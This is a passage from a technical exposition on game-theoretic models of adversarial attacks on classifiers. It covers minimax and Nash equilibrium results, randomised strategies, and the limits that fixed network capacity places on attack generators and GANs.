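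Measurable selection theorems show that a usable choice exists. They apply to the set of all pairs of an original input and a point to which the attacker may move it. If this set and the loss are regular enough, then for any chosen margin there is a measurable function that assigns each input a permitted point whose loss is within that margin of the highest available. For the 0–1 loss, Pydi and Jog set the margin to one half. Since this loss is either 0 or 1, a choice within one half of the maximum must reach it. For other losses, upper semi-continuity ensures that every ball contains a worst point, and a selection theorem then gives a measurable map that picks one for each input.

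A deterministic map is enough against a known classifier. Moving inputs at random can't help the attacker, because an average of several losses is never higher than the highest of them. Meunier and colleagues prove that this remains true if the defender picks a classifier at random, as long as the attacker knows the probabilities. They also settle whether an attacker who moves inputs at random causes the same risk as the usual one, which Pydi and Jog's earlier work had left open.

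*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* by Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) applies the same reasoning to a slightly different attacker, who may move each input any distance but incurs a penalty proportional to the square of that distance. The paper again shows that a measurable map can pick a best move for every input at once.

These results establish only that a map exists, not that a network of fixed size could represent it.

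### When the attacker has to move first

The situation changes if the attacker must choose an attack before seeing the classifier. Meunier and colleagues illustrate this with inputs on a line. Half of the inputs are at 0 and are labelled −1. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at +1, all labelled +1. The attacker may move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, f₁ and f₂. f₁ outputs +1 only to the left of −½, and f₂ only to the right of +½.

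Without an attack, each classifier gets one quarter of the inputs wrong. For example, f₁ labels the inputs at −1 and 0 correctly but labels those at +1 as −1.

Now suppose the attacker knows that the defender is using f₁. The attacker moves the inputs at −1 and +1 to 0, where f₁ wrongly outputs −1, and moves the inputs that started at 0 to −1, where f₁ wrongly outputs +1. f₁ misclassifies every input, so its adversarial risk is 1. By symmetry, f₂ also has an adversarial risk of 1.

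The defender can do better by tossing a fair coin to choose the classifier. The inputs that started at −1 and +1 are still misclassified, because the attacker can move them to 0, where both classifiers output −1. But the classifiers never both output +1 at the same point, so wherever the attacker moves the inputs that started at 0, at least one classifier gets them right. The attack on this half of the population therefore works at most half the time, and the adversarial risk falls to ½ + ¼ = ¾.

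The table gives the risk for each combination of choices, assuming that the attacker always moves the inputs at −1 and +1 to 0:

| Where the inputs at 0 go | Defender uses f₁ | Defender uses f₂ | Defender tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| To −1 | 1 | ½ | ¾ |
| To +1 | ½ | 1 | ¾ |
| To −1 or +1, by coin toss | ¾ | ¾ | ¾ |

If the attacker always sends these inputs to +1, a defender who knows this uses f₁ and holds the risk to ½. If the attacker instead tosses a coin for each input, the risk is ¾ whichever classifier the defender picks. When both sides toss coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This is a mixed Nash equilibrium, "mixed" because the players choose at random.

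The attacker needs the coin partly because half of the population sits at the same point, so a map has to send all of it to one place. If those inputs were spread evenly over a short interval around 0, a map could send the left half of the interval below −½ and the right half above +½. Each classifier would then get half of these inputs wrong, as with the coin.

### When it makes no difference who moves first

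Meunier and colleagues prove that the balance in the example is general. Let μ be the defender's probabilities of using each classifier, and let Q be a population of inputs that the attacker can produce within the ∞-Wasserstein ball. Then

inf over μ, max over Q of E[loss] = max over Q, inf over μ of E[loss]

("Inf", short for infimum, is the greatest lower bound, the counterpart of "sup".) The defender commits first on the left side, and the attacker does on the right. The two sides are equal as long as both players may randomise, so neither loses by committing first.

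The theorem assumes that the loss is nonnegative, bounded and upper semi-continuous in the input, and that closed balls in the input space are compact, as they are for real vectors of any fixed length. It holds for any number of classes, and also when the defender is limited to a particular family of classifiers, such as networks of one architecture. However, the defender must be free to choose any probabilities over that family, and the attacker must be free to produce any population in the ball.

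The proof relies on this freedom. Expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities, so a 50–50 mixture of two attacks causes the average of their losses. A mixture of two permitted attacks is also permitted, and so is the limit of any convergent sequence of permitted attacks. Minimax theorems need conditions of this kind, as does Bose and colleagues' result on attack generators.

The attacker always has a best strategy in this setting, but equality doesn't guarantee that the defender has one. The defender has one if the set of classifiers is finite, or if it is compact and the loss cannot jump upwards in the limit as the classifier's parameters change. With a continuous family of networks, the 0–1 loss can jump this way because a correct score may shrink to exactly zero, which counts as an error. The defender may then be able to get arbitrarily close to the best risk without reaching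 it, and the theorem gives only an approximate equilibrium.

Finding these strategies is difficult. In experiments with small colour photographs, Meunier and colleagues found that random mixtures of networks improved accuracy under attack by more than 1% over a single adversarially trained network. Training a mixture of two took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training. The researchers said the experiments required so much computation that it was difficult to draw precise conclusions.

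Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, developed an algorithm for a finite set of training examples, where an attack is one probability distribution over the ball around each example. They proved that an idealised version, which updates continuously instead of in steps, converges to a mixed equilibrium. They note that the game may have no equilibrium if neither side can randomise.

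### An equilibrium without randomised classifiers

Pydi and Jog reach a different conclusion about the defender. For two classes, the 0–1 loss and inputs that are lists of numbers, they prove that the game has a pure Nash equilibrium when the defender can use any region with a well-defined volume as A. In this equilibrium, the defender uses one fixed classifier and the attacker uses one fixed population for each label.

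If the two classes are equally common, the risk at equilibrium has a simple formula. Match every input of one class with an input of the other, and arrange the matching so that as few pairs as possible are more than 2ε apart. Let D be the share of pairs that are still too far apart. The lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve is

½ (1 − D)

The formula reflects what an attacker can do to a pair of inputs with different labels. If the two are within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move both to the midpoint, where the classifier will get one of them wrong. If 30% of pairs are too far apart for this, the other 70% produce one error for every two inputs, so the risk is 35%. The theorem shows that a single classifier can keep the attacker from raising the risk above 35%.

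This is consistent with the three-point example, in which the defender could only use f₁ and f₂. Every input of one class in that example is within 1 of every input of the other, and the limit is 2, so D is zero and the formula gives a risk of ½. A defender who may use any classifier can achieve this risk by always answering −1, and the attacker can guarantee it without randomising by moving every input to 0. Both sides needed to randomise in the original game because the defender had only two classifiers to choose from.

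Pydi and Jog extend the equality to other spaces in which any two points have a midpoint. There they guarantee only that some classifier comes as close to optimal as desired, not that an optimal one exists. They contrast their result with earlier work that found no equilibrium without randomisation, but that work studied a different game, in which the attacker was penalised for moving inputs, either in addition to obeying the limit or instead of it.

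### More classes and other losses

The 0–1 loss is hard to minimise directly, so training uses a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. Frank and Niles-Weed describe a minimax theorem that Frank had proved earlier for surrogate losses with two classes. Under this theorem, neither player gains by moving second, and the optimal attack consists of two measurable maps, one for each label. The attacker can therefore commit first without randomising, even though the defender may respond with any measurable function. The 2022 version assumed that the inputs have a density, but Frank's 2025 paper states the minimax equality for both the 0–1 loss and surrogate losses without that assumption.

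García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, cover any number of classes and a wide range of convex losses, including cross-entropy, which Meunier and colleagues' theorem excludes when the loss has no upper limit. They let the defender use any measurable function that assigns probabilities to the labels. The lowest adversarial risk among all such functions is a lower limit on what any neural network can achieve, and their formulas make it easier to compute. Their theorem also gives a formula for an optimal classifier, but with a hard limit at ε they have to assume that some measurable function satisfies it.

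A hard limit also makes the risk sensitive to tiny changes in the data, as Kim and Kwon (2026) show in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* with three equally common classes. The inputs are at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical changes, and the budget is 1. The attacker can move all three inputs to (0, 0), where the classifier can do no better than guess, so the lowest possible risk is ⅔. If the third input starts even slightly further to the left, it can no longer reach any point that either of the other two can reach. The classifier can then always recognise the third class and has to guess only between the first two, so the lowest possible risk drops to ⅓, however small the shift.

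An estimate from a finite sample may therefore be far from the true risk even when the sample closely resembles the population. Kim and Kwon address this by replacing the hard limit with a penalty that rises steeply with distance, such as (distance/ε)^p with p > 1. With p = 20, the penalty is about one millionth for a move of ε/2 and more than 3,000 for a move of 1.5ε. The attacker's payoff is the classifier's risk minus the average penalty, so the attacker hardly ever gains from long moves. Kim and Kwon prove that, with penalties of this kind, there is exactly one optimal attack for any number of classes, provided that the inputs of each class have a density and occupy a single connected region.

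## Why do proofs about attack generators assume unlimited capacity?

Proofs about attack generators usually let the attacker use any measurable function that respects the budget, because minimax theorems require mixtures and limits of permitted attacks to be permitted too. In practice, an attack generator is a neural network with a fixed number of parameters. Networks of one fixed size generally can't produce every mixture of their own attacks, and they may not be able to produce every limit either.

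### "Enough capacity" in GAN theory

The assumption was already part of the original theory of GANs. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to show that training ends with the generator's samples following the same distribution, p_g, as the real data, p_data. Their Proposition 2 states that p_g converges to p_data if both networks have "enough capacity", the discriminator reaches its best response at every step, and each update of p_g improves the generator's result against that response.

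For any p_g, the best discriminator gives a sample x the probability p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)) of being real. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator's expected loss is linear in p_g, so an equal mixture of two distributions has the average of their losses. Against the best discriminator, the loss is the maximum of these linear functions. It is therefore convex and has no separate valleys where a downhill search could get stuck. Its minimum is at p_g = p_data, and sufficiently small downhill steps lead there.

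These steps change p_g directly, but real training changes the generator's parameters. Suppose half of the real data are 0s and half are 1s, and the generator always outputs its single parameter θ. Mixing the distributions for θ = 0 and θ = 1 in equal parts matches the data perfectly. Averaging the parameters instead gives a generator that always outputs 0.5, a value that never appears in the data. The assumption of "enough capacity" excludes generators like this one. It also means that the generator must be able to represent the distributions the proof passes through on the way to p_data, as well as p_data itself.

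Goodfellow and colleagues wrote immediately after the proof that real networks represent only "a limited family" of distributions, and that working with parameters creates additional points where training can stall. They used networks anyway because networks perform very well in practice.

Later theorists kept the assumption or replaced it with something similar. Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks*, assumed that all models have "infinite capacities" and promised to point out where their conclusions would not carry over to real networks. Manisha and Gujar (2018), in the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, listed limitations of the original proof. The proof does not estimate how much capacity is enough or guarantee that the process finishes in a finite number of steps. It also requires training the discriminator to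 its optimum at every step, which is impossible in finite time.

In *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018) studied generators with a fixed set of parameters. They dismissed the case where the family of generators contains the real distribution, because the data in real applications are too complex. They asked instead whether the family contains a single best generator, whose distribution is closest to the real one. They proved that it does, but the proof requires the family of distributions to be convex and compact, along with some other conditions. A family is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member, and the one-parameter generator above fails this test. Biau and colleagues therefore avoided assuming unlimited capacity, but they had to assume directly the convexity and compactness it would have provided.

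### A game against an unseen classifier

Bose and colleagues applied the same reasoning to adversarial examples. Their attacker gets one attempt and can't inspect or query the target classifier. The attacker has the inputs to be altered and some training data similar to the target's, can train a stand-in classifier, and knows a class F of classifiers that contains the target. F can range from the target alone to every network of a certain general design.

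A reviewer asked whether training data might be even harder to obtain than the trained model. Bose and colleagues replied that every transfer attack needs such data to train its stand-in model.

In their game, the generator g commits first, so it must do well against the best response f in F. If V is the highest average loss that any generator can guarantee, the best generator causes a loss of at least V to every classifier in F, including the unseen target. This follows from the definition of V, without a minimax theorem. A generator of limited capacity comes with the same kind of guarantee, though perhaps with a lower loss.

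By Proposition 1, V would be no higher if the defender had to commit first and the attacker could respond. An attacker facing the best defender in F therefore gains nothing by seeing it. The result also implies that the game has a Nash equilibrium, which gives training a definite goal. However, most real targets are weaker than the best defender, and an attacker who could see one might do much more damage than V. For an attacker who knows that the target was trained on unaltered data, Bose and colleagues suggest adding a term to the generator's objective that rewards fooling a classifier trained that way.

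The proofs also define the generator's goal without referring to a particular classifier. The F-entropy of a population of altered inputs is the lowest average cross-entropy that any classifier in F can achieve on it. The best generator produces the population with the highest F-entropy, which is the hardest one for classifiers in F. Enlarging F can lower the F-entropy but never raise it. If F contains every measurable function, the F-entropy is the uncertainty about the label that no classifier could remove. For example, if an attacker can change every 3 and every 7 into the same grey image, and the two digits are equally common, the best possible classifier has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

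### Where the proof uses the assumption

Proposition 1 says that min and max can change places under four conditions:

- The loss is convex in the classifier's scores, as cross-entropy is.
- The distance measure is convex.
- The attacker may use any measurable g that keeps inputs within ε.
- The class F is convex.

The average loss depends on the generator g only through p_g, here the joint distribution of altered inputs and their labels, so the proof begins by replacing g with p_g. The loss is linear in p_g, which satisfies the condition a minimax theorem places on how the loss varies with the attacker's choice. The proof must still show that the set of all possible p_g is convex and compact.

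The set of populations that generators with unlimited capacity can produce is convex because a generator can choose at random between two others. For example, let g₁ and g₂ be permitted generators, and let the noise z be a random number between 0 and 1. A third generator, g₃, runs g₁ with noise 2z if z is below ½, and otherwise runs g₂ with noise 2z − 1. Its output always comes from g₁ or g₂, so it is within ε of the original input, and the resulting population is an equal mixture of the other two. The output of g₃ jumps at z = ½, which is possible for a measurable function but not for a network whose output varies continuously with z. Even an approximate version may need a larger network than g₁ or g₂.

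The generator that Bose and colleagues trained illustrates the problem. For each input, it picks one of K categories at random, where K is the number of classes, and computes one perturbation for each category. With ten classes it can produce at most ten versions of a given image, whereas choosing between two such generators by coin toss may produce twenty. It also can't reach every perturbation in the ball. According to the paper, the last layer computes a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, subtracts the original brightness and multiplies the result by ε. A pixel of brightness 0.60 can therefore fall by almost 0.6ε but rise by less than 0.4ε.

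Compactness requires that limits of permitted attacks are also permitted. For example, a generator might change a pixel by ε·tanh(az), where a is an adjustable weight and z is equally likely to be positive or negative. As a grows, the changes cluster ever more closely around −ε and +ε, but no finite weight produces exactly those values because tanh lies strictly between −1 and 1. A measurable function can produce them by outputting −ε for negative z and +ε for positive z.

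The argument is simple when there are finitely many possible inputs, as with images stored in 256 brightness levels. An attack is then a table that gives the probability of each permitted move from each input, and the set of these tables is convex and compact. For infinitely many inputs, Bose and colleagues use a theorem of Skorokhod about limits of distributions.

Finally, the proof applies a minimax theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953, which allows min and max to change places when both players' sets are convex, one of them is compact, and the payoff is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising player. The written proof omits a check of one further condition, which here requires that when a sequence of attacks approaches a limit, the loss at the limit is no lower than the value the losses approach. This holds for continuous classifiers on a bounded range of inputs.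 It can fail for classifiers whose output jumps, and these belong to the class of all measurable functions, which Bose and colleagues name as one of the two main cases their result covers. Frank's minimax theorem for two classes and surrogate losses allows such classifiers, so the conclusion holds at least in that setting, by a different proof.

The proof also requires the defender's set of classifiers, F, to be convex, which means that averaging the scores of any two classifiers in F gives another classifier in F. The class of all measurable functions is convex, as is the class of linear classifiers that use fixed features. The set of networks with one architecture isn't convex in general, and according to the appendix, the result has not been proved for neural networks. Meunier and colleagues avoid this requirement by letting the defender choose a classifier at random.

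### A dispute over the proof

Bose and colleagues published their paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where two of its four reviewers disputed Proposition 1. One called the proof questionable, and the other thought the result seemed to be false. Both doubted that the payoff had the shape Fan's theorem requires. In a reply that NeurIPS published with the reviews, the researchers explained that the payoff is convex in f and linear in p_g. One reviewer accepted this but observed that the proposition is about g, and that p_g does not depend linearly on g. The other asked why the researchers treated g and p_g as the same thing.

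Averaging two generators is different from choosing between them at random. Suppose g₁ brightens every pixel by ε and g₂ darkens every pixel by ε. Their average leaves the image unchanged and does no damage, but a coin toss between them gives an expected loss equal to the average of their two losses. This difference doesn't invalidate the proposition, which compares only the best losses each side can secure. Those losses depend on g only through p_g, so the proof can work with p_g throughout.

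The objection matters more for training, which adjusts the parameters of g and can't change p_g directly. Another reviewer similarly argued that nothing guarantees the training of deep networks will succeed. Bose and colleagues answered that convergence in such games is an open question and that proving it was beyond the scope of their paper, as it was for the original work on GANs. The fourth reviewer thought the mathematics looked sound, and the meta-review credited the paper with proving that some standard strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

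### Three defences of the assumption

Bose and colleagues defend letting the generator g be any measurable function by arguing that the assumption is standard, that neural networks are universal approximators, and that the set of networks is "almost convex".

The assumption of unlimited capacity is still standard. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) studies a game between a language model that generates text and a guardrail model meant to detect harmful inputs. The paper proves that the game has an equilibrium and that repeated updates converge to it. In the proof, a strategy is a probability distribution, and each update gives every possible text a new probability according to how badly the guardrail handles it. A language model with a fixed number of parameters can only approximate such an update.

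Assuming unlimited capacity is common, but it can still be harmful, depending on who does it. Defenders who assume too strong an attacker err on the side of caution. For Bose and colleagues, who were designing an attack, the assumption is optimistic because a trained network may not have the abilities they assume for their generator.

The universal approximation theorem shows that a network with one hidden layer can come as close as desired to any function in a very broad class, provided the layer is large enough. It is therefore reasonable to expect that some network comes close to the ideal generator, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network of a chosen size will. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues used the same theorem to argue that deep networks can at least represent classifiers that resist attack. They warned that the theorem doesn't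 establish whether training will find such a classifier, and the same limit applies to generators.

The claim about almost convex sets addresses what the proof needs more directly. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021) shows that a larger network can reproduce, at least approximately, a mixture of several smaller ones. The mixture may lie outside the original family, so the paper's minimax theorem is approximate, and its guarantee for each player holds only against smaller networks. The theorem also assumes that the payoff is linear in each player's model. Cross-entropy is convex in the classifier's scores but not linear, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the game of Bose and colleagues.

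Gidel and colleagues also question whether unlimited capacity is the right ideal. They observe that the best way to play the video game StarCraft II depends on whether a player can perform 10 or 100 actions per second. On this view, a player's limits are part of the game, and an equilibrium between limited players may be a more sensible goal than one no real player could reach. For adversarial examples, the goal would then be the best attack that a particular generator can produce rather than the best attack in the ball.

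### A game in which the best generator is simple

Sometimes an attacker assumed to have unlimited capacity needs little of it. Proposition 2 of Bose and colleagues covers a linear classifier that predicts one of two labels, +1 or −1, from the sign of the score w·x. The margin is the true label times the score, so it is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)).

With weights w = (2, −1), the input x = (0.3, 0.1) with label +1 has a margin of 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1, the attacker reduces the margin most by lowering the first number by 0.1, because its weight is positive, and raising the second by 0.1, because its weight is negative. The altered input (0.2, 0.2) has a margin of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the loss rises from 0.474 to 0.598.

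The drop of 0.3 is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, written ε‖w‖₁, and is the same for every input. The best change is always (−0.1, +0.1) for label +1 and (+0.1, −0.1) for label −1. An optimal generator against this classifier therefore needs only the label and these two stored changes.

The defender should choose the weights w* that minimise the average loss after every margin has fallen by ε‖w‖₁. Bose and colleagues prove that w* and the generator that shifts each class against it form a Nash equilibrium if no weight in w* is zero. The generator's shifts are already the worst for w*, so the attacker can't gain by changing them. Suppose the defender makes a small change to w* while the shifts stay fixed. Because no weight is zero, a small enough change flips no signs, and the same shifts are still the worst for the new weights. Since w* already minimises the loss under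 the worst shifts, the change can't help. The loss is convex in the weights, so a larger change can't help either.

Even here, alternating between the two players may not lead to equilibrium. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a similar linear game with a different loss. Suppose a feature averages +0.04 for label +1 and −0.04 for label −1, and the budget is 0.1. The sequence runs as follows:

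1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight.
2. The attacker shifts the averages to −0.06 and +0.06.
3. The classifier, retrained on the altered data, switches to a negative weight.
4. The attacker reverses the shifts, which makes the averages +0.14 and −0.14, and the classifier goes back to a positive weight.

Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough features of this kind, and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges. The game still has an equilibrium, in which the classifier uses none of these features. Proving that an equilibrium exists therefore does not show that training will reach it, even when the attacker can always find the worst perturbation.

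### One shift for every input

The two stored shifts matter because they point in opposite directions. Suppose instead that the generator must apply the same shift to all inputs, whatever their labels, and that the classifier's score is w·x + b, where b is an offset. The shift (−0.1, +0.1) lowers every score by 0.3, so the defender can restore the original scores by raising b by 0.3.

The effect on the order of play is easiest to see if the weights stay at (2, −1) and the defender chooses only b. Let the data consist of two equally common inputs, (0.3, 0.1) with label +1 and (−0.3, −0.1) with label −1. Both have a margin of 0.5 when b is zero. The table shows the average loss when both sides play as well as they can:

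| What the attacker may do | Attacker commits first | Defender commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Apply one common shift | 0.474 | 0.485 |
| Toss a coin for each input between two common shifts | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| Apply one shift per label | 0.598 | 0.598 |

In the top row, an attacker who commits first achieves nothing, because the defender adjusts the offset. If the defender commits first, the best offset is zero, and the common shift then reduces one margin to 0.2 and increases the other to 0.8, raising the average loss from 0.474 to 0.485. The order of play matters because a mixture of two common shifts is not a common shift, so the attacker's options aren't convex.

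With the coin toss, the attacker randomly raises or lowers each input's score by 0.3, and no single offset can undo both changes. The two orders now give the same loss, although this attacker is still much weaker than one who can use a different shift for each label. A minimax theorem can therefore hold for an attacker with very limited options. Unlimited capacity is a convenient way, but not the only way, to make the attacker's set of options convex and compact.

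A generator for the linear game can be this simple because all inputs with the same label need the same change. That stops being true when the classifier can have curved boundaries. Bose and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset in which each class forms a crescent in the plane. The best attack shifted each crescent as a whole against a linear classifier, but pushed the corners of the crescents towards each other against classifiers with polynomial features, so the right change depended on where an input lay. They found these changes by searching a grid around each point, which is feasible in two dimensions, but for images with thousands of pixels, a network has to compute them.

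## What can a generator of fixed size produce?

An attacker must choose a generator's architecture before training it, and training adjusts only that architecture's parameters. Bose and colleagues defend their assumption of unlimited capacity partly by citing universal approximation, but that is a property of networks of all sizes taken together, so it does not imply that a generator of fixed size has unlimited capacity.

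### What universal approximation promises

The universal approximation theorem concerns continuous functions on a closed and bounded set of inputs, such as all images with pixels between 0 and 1. For any such function g and any tolerance above zero, some network with one hidden layer has an output within that tolerance of g(x) for every x in the set. Other versions cover functions that jump, but they allow larger errors on a small share of the inputs.

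The network size needed depends on both the function and the tolerance, so the theorem gives no estimate of how close a network of a given size, such as one million parameters, can come to the best attack.

A lookup table illustrates how fast the required size might grow. Suppose the function's output never changes by more than its input does, measured by the ℓ∞ norm. To give the output to within 0.1, a table needs one entry for each cell of width 0.2. That is 5 entries for one pixel, 25 for two, and about 10^548 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Networks can exploit patterns that a table ignores, but the theorem does not guarantee that the best attack has such patterns. *How Well Can Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Densities* (Liang, 2017) cites a bound for smooth functions and networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t. The number of units in that bound grows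 as a power of one over the tolerance.

Size is only one reason a trained generator may perform poorly. Liang splits the error of a GAN into three parts, which arise because the generator may be unable to represent the target distribution, the discriminator may be a poor substitute for the measure of quality that matters, and the training data are finite. An attack generator has counterparts to all three, with the stand-in classifier in the role of the discriminator.

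The third part can be severe for a GAN. Liang proves that no method can learn every smooth distribution over 784 pixels quickly. With one degree of smoothness, halving the guaranteed error would take roughly 10^118 times as many samples. An attack generator has an easier task because it starts from a real image and only has to learn how to change it.

### Attacks that jump

The best attack may move two neighbouring inputs in opposite directions, which a continuous network can't do exactly. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the classifier errs only at or below −1 and at or above 1. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can move any input at or below 0.2 to −1, and any input at or above −0.2 to 1. The attacker can therefore cause an error on every input, so the adversarial error is 100%.

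A free attacker can achieve this by mapping negative inputs to −1 and all others to 1, a function that jumps at zero. Networks with the usual activation functions are continuous, and each has a largest slope L, its Lipschitz constant, so two inputs a distance t apart have outputs at most L·t apart.

If a deterministic generator has a slope of at most 20 and sends some inputs to −1 or below and others to 1 or above, its output must cross the gap of 2 between them. The crossing takes up an interval of inputs at least 2/20 = 0.1 long, and the classifier correctly classifies the outputs produced there. Since the whole input range has length 2, the generator fails to fool the classifier on at least 5% of the inputs.

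The generator could avoid the crossing by sending everything towards 1, but it would then miss the 40% of inputs below −0.2, which can't get that far. In general, a generator that switches sides misses at least 1/L of the inputs:

| Largest slope | Smallest share of inputs missed when switching sides |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Also giving the generator random noise does not lower these figures. For each value of the noise, the generator is an ordinary function of the input with the same limit on its slope, so it misses at least as many inputs as before. The noise can change which inputs it misses, which helps an attacker who can check the result and try again with new noise, but not one who gets a single attempt.

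The number of parameters hardly matters in this example. Two hidden units are enough for a slope of 20:

g(x) = −1 + ReLU(20x + 1) − ReLU(20x − 1)

This function stays at −1 up to x = −0.05, rises to 1 at x = 0.05 and stays there. Replacing both 20s with 1,000 cuts the loss to 0.1% without adding a unit. The slope depends on how large the weights may be, and designers often restrict the weights to keep training stable. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) mention in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* that BigGAN, a large image generator, uses spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input.

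The number of units matters more when the best attack changes direction many times. A generator that takes a single number as input and has one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units produces a graph of at most 101 straight pieces. Each piece can cross the gap at most once, so the generator can switch sides at most 101 times, however large its weights are.

### Noise that comes in one piece

An attacker who has to commit before seeing the classifier may need to choose at random between several moves, and continuity causes a second problem here. Generators usually get their randomness from Gaussian noise, whose values have no gaps. If a continuous generator outputs −1 for one noise value and 1 for another, it must also output every number between −1 and 1 for the noise values in between. Tanielian and colleagues state a general lemma that the possible outputs of such a generator always form one connected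 set. The generator therefore can't produce two separate clusters and nothing else.

Using a generator of fixed size may only slightly reduce the risk that the attacker can guarantee. In Meunier and colleagues' game with inputs on a line, the attacker has to move the inputs at 0 to −1 or +1 with equal probability. One of the two classifiers errs on these inputs only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of +½. Suppose that a generator computes the new position as 20z, clipped at −1 and +1, where z is standard Gaussian noise. About 2% of the draws land between −½ and +½, where neither classifier errs, so the guaranteed risk falls from 0.75 to 0.745.

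Tanielian and colleagues prove a general limit for two equally common clusters a distance D apart. Let α be the generator's precision, here the share of its outputs that fall inside the clusters. If it samples both clusters equally and its slope is at most L, then

α + (D / (L√(2π))) · exp(−q²/2) ≤ 1

where q is the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability α/2. When α is close to 1, this means that the generator wastes at least about 0.4·D/L of its outputs. For a gap of 2 and a slope of 20, the figure is 4%. Noise with more dimensions offers no escape. The proof rests on a theorem about Gaussian distributions, which implies that a flat cut is the cheapest way to divide the noise into two halves.

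The limit on precision falls as the number of clusters grows. Suppose the gap between clusters numerically equals the largest slope, and the generator covers every cluster, giving each an equal share of the noise. A second theorem in the paper then limits precision to about 75% for 10 clusters, 33% for 100 and 21% for 1,000. The researchers expect the true limits to be lower, since nobody knows the best way to divide the noise among three or more clusters.

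In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) extend the argument to every model that turns Gaussian noise into data with a single deterministic network. They prove that such a network needs a large slope to fit well-separated clusters, and give lower bounds on the error under two standard measures of the difference between distributions. Because limiting the slope is a common way to stabilise training, designers must trade stability against accuracy. In their experiments, diffusion models, which generate data in many small steps, did not have this problem.

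*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives two ways to avoid the difficulty, which are to draw the noise from a disconnected set or to make the generator discontinuous. The paper's method uses several generators and learns how often to use each. Bose and colleagues' attack generator takes the first route by choosing at random among a fixed number of categories. Tanielian and colleagues suggest discarding outputs wherever the generator's slope is unusually steep, since those tend to fall between clusters. This needs no retraining.

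### What a finite opponent fails to notice

A generator of fixed size is usually trained against a discriminator of fixed size, which makes its task easier. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, studied how much a discriminator with p parameters can detect. If a generator memorises m real samples and outputs one of them at random, an ideal discriminator could tell its output from the real distribution almost perfectly, because the generator never produces anything new. But a discriminator with p parameters can barely tell them apart once m is large enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping the discriminator's advantage below ε requires m to be about p/ε². For a million parameters and an advantage of 0.1, that is around 100 million samples.

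The proof relies on the fact that although a discriminator with p parameters can take infinitely many forms, only a limited number of them behave noticeably differently. Each discriminator therefore gives a large enough sample nearly the same average score as it gives the full distribution. A generator that wins such a game can fool discriminators of that size, but its output may have little variety.

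Arora and colleagues used the same method to show that the game has an approximate solution. If for every point there is a generator that can concentrate its output nearby, an infinite mixture of generators can copy the real distribution as closely as desired. Drawing T generators at random from an ideal mixture gives a finite mixture that does almost as well against every discriminator with p parameters, and T needs to grow only slightly faster than p. Against this finite mixture, the discriminator can do little better than answer ½ every time.

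The last step combines the T generators into one network:

1. The network runs the same noise through all T generators side by side.
2. An extra noise number falls into one of T equally likely intervals. A small two-layer part of the network converts it into T switches, of which one is on and the others are off.
3. Every generator whose switch is off gets a large negative number added in its last layer, and the ReLU units there turn the result into zero.
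4. A final layer adds up the outputs, so only the selected generator contributes.

The switches are continuous, so two generators are both partly on for a small share of the noise. Steeper switches make that share smaller. If the original generators and discriminators have p parameters each, the combined generator has about p² parameters, again ignoring logarithms. This larger network and the discriminator that always outputs ½ form an approximate equilibrium in which neither player randomises over networks.

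As in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, players who keep responding to each other may never settle, even if the generator is large enough. Arora and colleagues give an example with three real points equally spaced around a circle. The generator also outputs three points, so it could match the real ones exactly. But if its points all start in the same place and each side in turn plays its best response, they stay together and move from one real point to another forever. *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) presents a training method that converges to an equilibrium with randomised players, but its guarantee covers only "semi-shallow architectures".

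### Games without an equilibrium

If the players can't randomise over networks and the generator is too limited to match the data, there may be no equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove this in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) for data from a Gaussian distribution wider than any the generator can produce.

In the one-dimensional case, let the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator outputs wz + u, where z is standard Gaussian noise, w lies between −1 and 1, and u can be any number. It comes closest to the data with w = 1 and u = 0, but its output is still too narrow. The best discriminator against it gives a sample at 0 a 33% probability of being real and a sample at 3 a 94% probability, because extreme values are much more common in the real data. If this discriminator stays fixed, the generator can improve its result by making u large, which moves its samples far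 from zero. This generator and discriminator are therefore not in equilibrium, and neither is any other pair.

Randomising solves the problem in this example. If the generator keeps w = 1 and draws u from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, its samples have variance 1 + 3 = 4, exactly like the data. No single permitted generator can reproduce this mixture. The discriminator can then do no better than output ½, and neither side gains by changing its strategy.

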